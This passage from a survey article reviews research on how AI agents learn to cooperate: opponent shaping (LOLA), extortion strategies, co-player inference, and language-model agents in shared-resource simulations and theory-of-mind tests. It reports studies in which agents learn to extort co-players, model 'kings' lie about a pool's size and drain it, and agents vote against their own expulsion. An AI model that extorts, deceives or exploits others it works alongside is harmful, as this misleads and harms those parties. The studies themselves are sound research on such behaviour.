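A LOLA agent in Row's position changes x in proportion to

−0.5y + η × (1.5 − 0.5x) × 1.5.

If x and y are both 0.5 and η is 0.2, this is −0.25 + 0.375 = 0.125. Row therefore returns more favours, although it still optimises only its own reward.

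Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents' policies were consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. In another comparison, a LOLA agent got −1.28 against a naive learner, which got −1.54. Two naive learners got −1.99 each, so a selfish agent has a reason to switch to LOLA.

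A deeper version of LOLA assumes that its co-player uses LOLA. When it played an ordinary LOLA agent, that assumption was correct, but it got −1.17 and the other agent got −1.14. Two ordinary LOLA agents did better, getting −1.04 each.

### What LOLA has to assume

A LOLA agent needs to know its co-player's policy, how the co-player learns and how large its learning steps are. The first requirement is the easiest to relax. Foerster and colleagues had agents estimate each other's policies from behaviour in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's policies, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

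A deeper problem is that LOLA assumes its co-player is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent whenever this assumption is false, including when the co-player also uses LOLA. Two LOLA agents are misaligned in the same way as two ToM-1 agents, because each assumes the other is one level below it.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes how predicting another agent's learning can go wrong. Both agents are "arrogant" in that each pushes ahead because it expects the other to adjust. Neither adjusts, so both do worse. LOLA can also move agents away from a stable outcome that naive learners would have kept. Its success in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't guarantee good results in other games.

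A different approach pairs a slow learner with a fast one. The slow learner trains over many of the fast learner's updates, so it learns from experience how to influence them. This doesn't require a formula for how the fast learner updates, but the designer has to decide in advance which agent is fast and which is slow.

### Extortion

An agent that can influence a learner may use that influence to extort it. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. Such a strategy leaves the other player only slightly better off for cooperating, while the player using it takes most of the gains.

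Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. An extortioner could cooperate after 60% of its co-player's cooperative moves and defect after every defection. A co-player that always cooperates gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, and the extortioner gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. This split is unfair, but 0.2 is better than the 0 from mutual defection, so a co-player that learns to maximise its own reward will keep cooperating.

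Extortion doesn't work on a player that never adapts. It also fails when both players try it in full, because each waits for the other to cooperate more. For either to gain anything, at least one has to make a better offer.

### Cooperation without a built-in learning rule

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses extortion to explain how agents might learn to cooperate without LOLA's assumptions or separate fast and slow learners. The researchers, all at Google, trained agents to play 100-round games of Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Each agent used a recurrent network to remember the whole game so far.

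An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of co-player it had.

The researchers tested two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard model-free method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is model-based. A PPI agent learns a single model that predicts its observations, its rewards and its own actions. To choose an action, it uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and follows the policy

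π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a)),

where h is the history of the game, p is the model's prediction of what the agent will do, and Q is the average simulated reward after action a. The agent therefore starts from what it would normally do and shifts towards actions that lead to better results. The researchers then retrain the model on the new games, so the improved behaviour becomes the new prediction, and repeat the process 30 times.

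Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners, in experiments with ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then made two changes separately:

- **They told each agent who its co-player was.** At the start of a game, it received the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a signal that it was playing another learner. The agents learned to defect against each other.
- **They removed the fixed strategies.** The agents then trained only with another learner and again learned to defect.

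The first result is surprising because the agents cooperated less when they had more accurate information about their co-players. Weis and colleagues think the agents cooperated in the original experiment because they had to work out whom they were playing and adapt during the game. An agent that already knows whom it is playing can use one policy for each fixed strategy and a separate one for learners. It no longer has to respond to what a learner does, so the learner has little to gain by trying to influence it.

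### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy during the game and switch to the best response. The network's weights stayed the same throughout a game, so the agent was adapting through its memory.
2. **Vulnerability to extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms.
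3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more during a game. Training then reinforced this behaviour, so they cooperated more from one game to the next.

In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. Playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by other learners. Early in training, both kinds of agent tried to extort another learner at the start of a game and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reward cooperation.

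The evidence for the third stage is weaker for A2C. Two A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. In the second stage, A2C learned a harsher form of extortion than PPI did. Its extortioner got about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for PPI's, but they played against different victims, and the A2C victim may have been easier to exploit.

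A2C's success shows that agents can learn to cooperate in this game without an explicit model. They still had to infer something about the co-player, because in the original experiment they could choose a good response only by using the history of the game. This supports the weaker claim that cooperation requires implicit prediction. The PPI agents were more stable in the third stage, possibly because they had an explicit model, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

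The first of the two changes also complicates the idea that understanding leads to cooperation. Cooperation seems to have depended on the agents' ability to respond to each other during a game, and a better description of the co-player made this less necessary. An agent that remains open to influence also takes a risk, since a co-player that does not adapt in return could keep exploiting it.

Weis and colleagues hope the same process will work for large language models, which can also adapt to new information without changing their weights. Their experiments used small networks and one game with two players and two options. These experiments don't show whether the process works in larger groups, or in an environment such as a fishery, where an agent may be unable to see who has defected.

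### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that models a co-player's predictions should also consider that those predictions are about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that do this. The team overlaps with that of Weis and colleagues.

A standard Bayesian agent considers different possible environments and treats its own policy as something separate. Meulemans and colleagues' "embedded" agent considers different possible universes, λ, each of which describes the environment, the other agents and the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations. When it takes an action a after a history h, it updates the probability w of each universe:

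w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of that action in universe λ, and ρ(a | h) is the average probability over all the universes it considers possible. The agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in. If some of these universes contain other agents that think as it does, the action is also evidence about what those agents will do.

The clearest example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks the other is a copy with probability P and otherwise an unrelated agent that cooperates with probability q. Its expected rewards are

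cooperate: 2P + 2(1 − P)q

defect: 1 + 2(1 − P)q.

Cooperation is better if P is above 1/2. If the agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, defection is always better by 1.

This calculation depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Since the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, a causal decision theorist would defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it fits the way current AI models calculate conditional probabilities. Their mathematics assumes the evidential approach, so it does not settle the dispute between the two theories.

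Identical agents can come to cooperate even if they don't know at first that they are alike. In another of the researchers' examples, two identical agents play many rounds but care only about the current one. Each initially gives a 0.1 probability to the other being a copy, and thinks an unrelated agent would defect about half the time. Both defect at first. Each time they make the same choice, the probability they give to being copies rises, from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and then 0.64. After four rounds it is above 1/2, so they cooperate from then on. They would defect forever if they initially gave too little probability to being copies, compared with the chance that an unrelated agent would always defect.

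### Why the equilibrium changes

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test when agents resemble each other, because if one agent had chosen differently, a copy of it would have too. They define an "embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response when the agent takes these connections into account. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

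The definition requires an agreed rule for what the others would do if an agent acted differently. In a weaker version, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent can have its own beliefs about this. Its policy must be the best response to those beliefs, and the beliefs must correctly predict what actually happens. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games.

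But beliefs that correctly predict what happens can still be wrong about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose two unrelated agents each believe that the other will cooperate if and only if they do. This belief leads both to cooperate, and since neither ever defects, neither finds out whether the belief is false.

### How far this is from a working system

The theorem's most important condition is that each agent must initially give some probability to the universe it is really in, as in Kalai and Lehrer's result described earlier. That universe contains other agents that are making their own predictions. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to the possibilities it considers, its best response may change. The second agent then has to consider the first agent's new policy, which may change its best response as well, and the process may never end.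 The agents therefore need a set of possibilities that already includes the policies of agents who reason using that same set.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that suitable sets of universes exist, even when they include every universe a computer program could describe. A universe's initial probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simpler universes start out more probable. This favors universes with similar agents, because a program can describe an agent once and reuse the description.

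No computer could run such an agent exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. The theory also builds on AIXI, an ideal single agent that considers every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. One way to handle agents that reason about each other is to give them a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But an agent may be unable to tell when the guesses have settled, so it would not know when to act on them.

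Weis and colleagues describe PPI as a practical approximation of these ideal agents. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, but it has a small network, looks only 15 rounds ahead and considers far fewer than all possible universes. Its success does not show that predicting oneself leads to cooperation, because the A2C agents learned to cooperate in the same experiment without predicting their own actions.

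## Do language-model agents that understand a shared resource preserve it?

Most of the agents described so far learned by playing the same game many thousands of times. A language-model agent can read the rules of a new game and start playing at once. Researchers can also question it about the rules, which lets them compare its predictions about a shared resource with what it does to that resource.

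### GovSim

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues made this comparison with GovSim, the simulation behind the five-person fishery described earlier. GovSim also has a pasture, where shepherds decide how many sheep to graze, and a river, where factory owners decide how much to produce, and therefore pollute. The arithmetic is the same in all three. Five copies of one language model play the five agents, and they can talk freely after each month's harvest. A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the resource collapses.

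The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all twelve months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most models never did, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run. The models did better in the fishery than in the other two settings, perhaps because a fisher only has to track fish, while a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass.

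To find out why some models did better, the researchers gave them four tests outside the simulation, each with 150 problems. They then compared the scores with how long each model's groups survived:

| Skill tested | R² |
|---|---|
| Working out how the resource changes | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable harvest alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the safe limit when told that everyone harvests equally | 0.76 |
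| Calculating the safe limit after forming a belief about the others' harvests | 0.82 |

R² is the share of the variation in survival time between models that is explained by a straight-line fit to their test scores. Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group.

The comparison is weaker evidence than these high numbers suggest. A more capable model will probably be better at arithmetic, negotiation and following instructions, so its test scores and survival time could both be high without one causing the other. The four scores would also tend to rise together, so it would be hard to tell which skill mattered. The test with the highest R² required much the same decision as the simulation, so it measured both whether a model can make a prediction and how it uses one.

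No model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time when deciding alone, yet the best ones preserved the resource in about half of their runs. Discussion seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

### What if everyone did it?

Piatti and colleagues also tried giving agents the prediction they seemed to be missing. They added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the safe limit. The reminder was based on universalization, the idea from moral philosophy that an action should be judged by what would happen if everybody did it. Groups with the reminder survived four months longer on average.

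This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers compared each model with itself. But the reminder also stated the safe limit, so an agent no longer had to calculate it. The improvement could have come from the stated limit, from the moral idea, or from being reminded of the consequence when choosing.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs of each setup and got similar results. Without the reminder, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted twelve months, and the smaller models from the original study lasted no more than two. The reminder extended GPT-3.5's survival from one month to twelve, but two older Llama 2 models still exhausted the lake in the first month.

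Among the newer models tested, DeepSeek-V3 needed no reminder and caught 119 tons per agent out of a sustainable maximum of 120. GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons per agent in the first month and emptied the lake, but with the reminder it kept fish in the lake for all twelve months and caught the full 120 tons per agent.

Agents can preserve a resource and still manage it poorly. Without the reminder, GPT-4o preserved the fish in every run, but it did so by catching only 71 tons per agent, far below the limit. With the reminder, it caught 116 tons per agent.

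Changing the story helped the weaker models even more than the reminder did. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which agents had to clear away rubbish before it made the house unlivable. They kept the mathematical structure the same, but most of the models that had failed as fishers, including GPT-4o-mini, now lasted twelve months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. If a model can handle the arithmetic in one story but not the other, lack of ability can't fully explain its failure in the fishery.

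Survival also depended on the other agents in the group. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in all three runs. If the GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80, which gives the others time to persuade it to take less. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived in only one of three runs, and groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents always failed. Skilled partners were not always enough, since a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent failed in all three runs.

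### A commons with a king

By 2026, most models could preserve a simple commons when all the agents had equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a simulation called SovSim, based on a laboratory experiment with people. Four agents share a pool of $120. In each of twelve rounds, an agent can take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. The agents cannot talk to each other. An agent that takes z dollars in a round receives a payoff of

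z/3 + (money left in the pool)/4.

The agents can safely take a total of $60 from a full pool, or $15 each. In the basic version, ten of the eleven models took little enough to last all twelve rounds in every run. The other model, o4-mini, lasted all twelve rounds in two of its five runs.

Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but is still limited to $30. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and is free to lie. The table combines the results for all eleven models, with five runs each:

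| Version of the game | Runs that lasted twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 52 of 55 |
| A boss | 36 of 55 |
| A king | 15 of 55 |
| A king who announces the size of the pool | 7 of 55 |

Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run with an ordinary king. Seven models survived none of those runs, including GPT-5, which had lasted twelve rounds every time with a boss. Across the six models that Borah studied most closely, groups lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The limit on how much a boss could take protected the pool, but it didn't make any agent better at predicting how the pool would change.

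Better models only partly explain why the symmetric commons survived in 2026. GPT-4o-mini emptied the GovSim lake in a month but lasted twelve rounds in every run of SovSim's basic version. Agents gain less from taking more in SovSim. An agent that takes an extra $3 gets 1 more from the first part of its payoff but loses 0.75 from the second, for a net gain of only 0.25, while a fisher in GovSim keeps the full value of every extra ton.

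### Why correct answers did not save the pool

Borah gave six of the models tests like those in GovSim. In one test, the model had to choose a sustainable amount to take from a pool of a given size. GPT-4o-mini got all 50 questions right, but its groups collapsed after one round when they had a king. All six models calculated the pool's regrowth almost perfectly, and all scored at least 92% when choosing between taking as much as possible now and a sustainable plan that would yield more in total.

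Borah concludes that the dominant agent's choices caused the collapses, not poor reasoning. Across these six models, the larger the share of the remaining pool the dominant agent took, the less time the group survived (r = −0.93). GPT-4o-mini's dominant agents took 96% of what was left, on average, while its other agents never took more than their fair share.

The correlation comes partly from the rules, because a king who takes nearly everything leaves less than $12, which ends the game. In games with a king, the ordinary agents run by o4-mini also took more than their fair share in every round, and those run by GPT-5 did so nearly two-thirds of the time.

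The king was also a copy of the model that had answered the questions correctly. Emptying the pool early was a bad plan even for a selfish king. Suppose the other three take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. If the king takes all of it, it gets 25 and the game is over. If it takes $15, it gets 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the pool returns to $120. Over twelve rounds, taking $15 each time would give the king 240.

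One possible explanation is that the agents were unclear about their goal. Their instructions gave the formula for a single month's payoff, which is highest when an agent takes everything, but did not tell them to maximise the total over the year. One GPT-4o-mini king with $78 available wrote that it would take $72 to maximise its payoff. GPT-4o's kings usually took about $15 in each round but the last, when they took about $75 and explained that there was no future growth left to protect. They used their prediction of the environment to decide when restraint was worthwhile.

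Borah also checked whether the word "king" had encouraged the models to act like tyrants. Replacing the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D" barely changed how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved.

Lying had less effect on survival than the power to take everything. The kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, but their groups did not collapse significantly sooner than groups with an ordinary king. The lies mainly helped kings get a larger share. In a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement, but its groups still lasted only 1.2 rounds on average.

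### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

In SovSim, agents took too much. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that agents can also give too much. They ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma, which economists and biologists use to study cooperation on problems such as climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a probability p that everyone loses everything. A player who has paid x in total therefore has an average payoff of

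40 − x if the group reaches the target, and (1 − p)(40 − x) if it does not.

A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that much, everyone keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of loss. The two outcomes are equal when p is one half. The group does best by contributing just enough to reach the target when the risk is higher than that, and by contributing nothing when it is lower. At a risk of 10%, each player keeps an average of 36 if nobody contributes and only 20 if everyone contributes a fair share, so an agent that looks cooperative may be helping to make the group poorer.

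The researchers tested five models. In the first set of games, all six players were copies of the same model. They also stopped some games to ask which strategy would give a higher average payoff: paying 2 in every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. They asked this in separate calls to the model, so the answers could not affect the game. The table shows the average amount each player paid at three levels of risk, and how often the model answered correctly:

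| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 46% |

Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk and the money could not help anyone. GPT-5.6 Luna did not, but it paid the same at 10% risk as at 90%. People are more sensitive to risk. In the original experiment with human groups, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

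The three models with the most correct answers changed their answers as the risk changed, but paid about the same amount. At a risk of 10%, 97% of their answers during the first half of the game were that paying nothing would be better, yet the players that gave those answers paid an average of 20.1 units over the whole game. At a risk of 90%, the average payment was 20.3 units.

Qwen3-235B had a different problem, because its players stopped contributing too early. They usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, which brought the pool to about 108, but nearly all of them contributed nothing in the last round. They reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, although every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its previous contribution. This habit could also make other groups fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target when it played with copies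 of itself, but five of its agents playing with one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

### Playing with scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five partners that followed a fixed script. The partners always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average payment. The best response is to pay nothing if the partners always pay 0, because the target is out of reach, or if they always pay 4, because the group will reach it without the model's help. With the other two kinds of partner, the best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units when it is above.

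The models played optimally in only 186 of these 1,000 games, each time by paying a fair share. Paying a fair share was a best response in 300 of the games, so the models may have succeeded only when their usual behaviour happened to be right.

With partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed another 11 or 12 units, on average, after the target had become impossible to reach. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped contributing at that point. A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute something at first to see how they respond, but that reason no longer applies once the target is out of reach.

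The models responded to their partners to some extent. When a model's partners always contributed the same amount, their behaviour accounted for at least 69% of the variation in the model's own contributions, for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk, including how its effect varied between partners, accounted for no more than 5%. Risk would have accounted for half of the variation for a player that always made the best response.

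### How far the result can be trusted

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies, choosing models that a developer might use to run many agents at once. The strongest models might behave differently. The experiments used one game, in English, with ten runs per condition.

Caution could explain some of the payments at low risk. At a risk of 10%, a player who strongly dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But when there is no risk, the choice is between a certain 20 units and a certain 40, and nobody who wants more money would choose 20. Caution can't explain payments made after the outcome is settled either. Some of those may be due to arithmetic mistakes, because the players had to add up the pool themselves.

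The prompt also affected how much the models paid. The researchers called the pool a "climate account" and wrote that the group "must" reach the target, but they never told the players what to aim for. Neutral wording changed little. When the researchers also told players that only their own final payoff mattered, the average payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 4.8 for Qwen3-235B, while Grok 4.20 still paid almost 37. These models may therefore have paid partly because they took the target as their goal.

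Stating the goal did not make most models respond properly to the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and a fair share at 90% (20.1). The researchers did not test telling players to maximise the group's payoff, so it is unclear whether the models needed a selfish goal or just a clear one.

### Stating a prediction and acting on it

A model can make a correct prediction when asked and still fail to use it when choosing an action. Dafoe and colleagues' definition of understanding requires an agent to take adequate account of the consequences of its actions. A GPT-4o-mini king that empties the pool therefore does not meet this definition, despite its perfect test score. The tests measure only whether the model can make the prediction when asked.

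Test scores may have been more informative in GovSim than in SovSim because many of the 2024 models could not reliably do the calculations, so a test could identify the ones that could. In SovSim, nearly every model could calculate how the pool would regrow, so this skill can't explain why some groups survived and others didn't.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt a model to calculate, while a request for a move may trigger a default such as splitting the cost equally. The universalization reminder fits this explanation, because the agent saw the consequence just when it had to choose. But having no chance to think can't be the whole explanation, since SovSim's agents had to write out their reasoning before every decision.

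The collective-risk question also left out how the other players would respond if one of them stopped paying. It described two complete outcomes and asked which paid more, so a correct answer did not show that a model could work out what to do in the game. Huynh and colleagues therefore describe a gap between answers and play, and make no claim about what the models were calculating as they played.

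### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a modified version of the GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and permanently left the game if it ran out of food and savings. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects, and vote on them.

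Rehm tested three versions of the lake. One could sustainably supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the agents needed. In another, supply started high and fell, so the agents had just enough over the whole game if they saved early. In the third, the sustainable catch fell to 28, enough for only four agents. The table shows the percentage of 40 runs that lasted twelve rounds, and the percentage that did so without anybody starving:

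| Lake | Lasted, no laws | Lasted, with laws | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 72.5 | 85.0 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Just enough | 20.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Too little | 20.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Even these newer models often failed when fish were plentiful, although the need to eat makes this version harder than the original. The ability to make laws seemed to help there, but the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

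When fish were scarce, agents often proposed a solution and then rejected it. About 17% of proposals would have expelled a member whom the preview named, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on different versions of one law. They approved it 8% of the time when the law would immediately expel an agent named in the preview, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

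An agent that votes against expulsion may still understand the shortage. It may vote that way to avoid sacrificing a member or being expelled next. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for expulsion, and 3% of the time when the preview named Qwen's own agent.

On the lake with too little fish, letting the models reason at greater length raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%, although reasoning models free-ride in some other games. All eleven successful groups expelled at least one member. Giving the community 100 units of savings at the start also led to 27.5% of runs in which nobody starved. The savings could cover a shortage of 7 units a round for fourteen rounds, as long as the agents passed a law to share them out. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with savings kept all five members.

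## How well do language-model agents understand and work with others?

In the shared-pool tests, many language models could predict what would happen to the pool but did not act on their predictions. Many tests of how well models understand other agents can miss the same problem because they consist only of questions.

### The false-belief test

The best-known test of this kind is the false-belief test, such as the Sally-Anne task described earlier. A language model might read that Anne moved Sally's ball from a basket to a box while Sally was away. It should answer that Sally will look for the ball in the basket.

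*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) points out that a model may answer correctly because it has learned the usual pattern of such stories, and that small changes to a story can affect its answers. Psychologists have argued that even in people the test covers only part of theory of mind, and that someone can understand what a belief is without thinking about other people's beliefs unprompted. The psychologist Geoff Bird told a workshop that researchers should abandon inadequate tests (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, *ToM4AI 2026*, 2026).

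The model's answer also has no effect on what happens in the story. A model that had to help Sally, instead of answering a question about her, should tell her that the ball is in the box. A model could correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket and still fail to tell her this, and the story test would not reveal that failure.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt rationally to their behaviour. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind, on the assumption that a model that can make a prediction will also use it. That assumption is usually fair for people, but not for language models.

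They measured literal theory of mind by the percentage of a partner's moves that a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind, they used the average regret per round,

(1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, r is the reward the model got and r* is the reward it would have got from the best response to that partner.

In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper has a regret of 0, and one who chooses at random has an average regret of 1. The table includes a simple learning program for comparison:

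| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner almost as well as the program did, but played little better than chance. Choosing evenly at random between the three moves is the Nash equilibrium of this game and protects a player against a clever opponent, but it is a poor strategy against an opponent that always plays rock.

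Reminding a model of its prediction did not solve the problem. When Mixtral received its own predictions before each move, its regret was still 0.64. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when it was told what its partner was about to do.

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, showed the opposite pattern. It played better than it could have by relying on its own predictions, so a good score on either measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. It also did badly with some partners that reacted to its moves. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, it predicted 89% of the partner's moves but earned 4.8 points less per round than the best response would have, while the program fell only 0.25 points short.

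A model can have low regret without cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that cooperates with a partner who always cooperates has higher regret than one that exploits that partner. Riemer and colleagues see this as a further reason to measure functional theory of mind, since the measurement would show how far a model can exploit others.

They tested open models from early 2025 or before. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. Language models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, including tit-for-tat, but adapted less well than people when conditions changed.

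### Inferring a belief and using it

A partner that always plays rock is easy to predict. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a much newer model, against opponents that learn. They used a version of hide-and-seek that works like matching pennies. The seeker gains a point if the two players' choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The opponents are computer programs, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent predicts the model will do and how likely that opponent is to make each move.

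This allowed them to test three abilities separately, in small experiments:

- **Following known rules.** When GPT-5.4 received the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly 96% of the time.
- **Inferring a belief.** Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had to work out from past rounds what the opponent expected it to do. Its estimates had about twice the average squared error of always answering "50%".
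- **Using a belief.** When GPT-5.4 relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, it chose the better option in 67% of 54 decisions. When the researchers gave it the true belief, this rose to 96%.

GPT-5.4 therefore struggled to infer a correct belief, though it could use one. Llama 2 made a correct prediction but didn't use it. A simple rule about which way to move would be enough to turn the true belief into a good choice, so the third result doesn't necessarily show sophisticated reasoning about minds.

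The model's winnings alone would not have revealed the problem. If an opponent chooses left 90% of the time, a player who estimates that probability at 55% will make the same move as one who estimates it at 90%.

Of the tests described here, hide-and-seek comes closest to isolating the ability to predict other players, because the players cannot communicate, each round needs little planning, and the rules set each player's goal. But it is a game of pure conflict, so it doesn't test whether a model would use its predictions to cooperate.

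### Telling agents to think about each other

If models don't use their predictions unprompted, it might help to make them write the predictions down first. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests this with groups of three agents that supply a city. One delivers food, one medicine and one security. Every district uses 10 units of each resource per turn, and its health falls if it has fewer than 20 units of any of them. The agents take turns and message each other about their plans.

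The researchers tested four versions of each group. In the first, the agents sent messages and acted. In the second, they also wrote down what they expected the others to do. In the third, they instead wrote down their own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked these for contradictions. The fourth version did both.

| Model | Did the additions help? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | It did well in every version |
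| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its results were similar to GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its results were in between and went up and down |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | It did worst overall but improved with both additions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | It improved with predictions about others, then got worse when the researchers also added checked beliefs |

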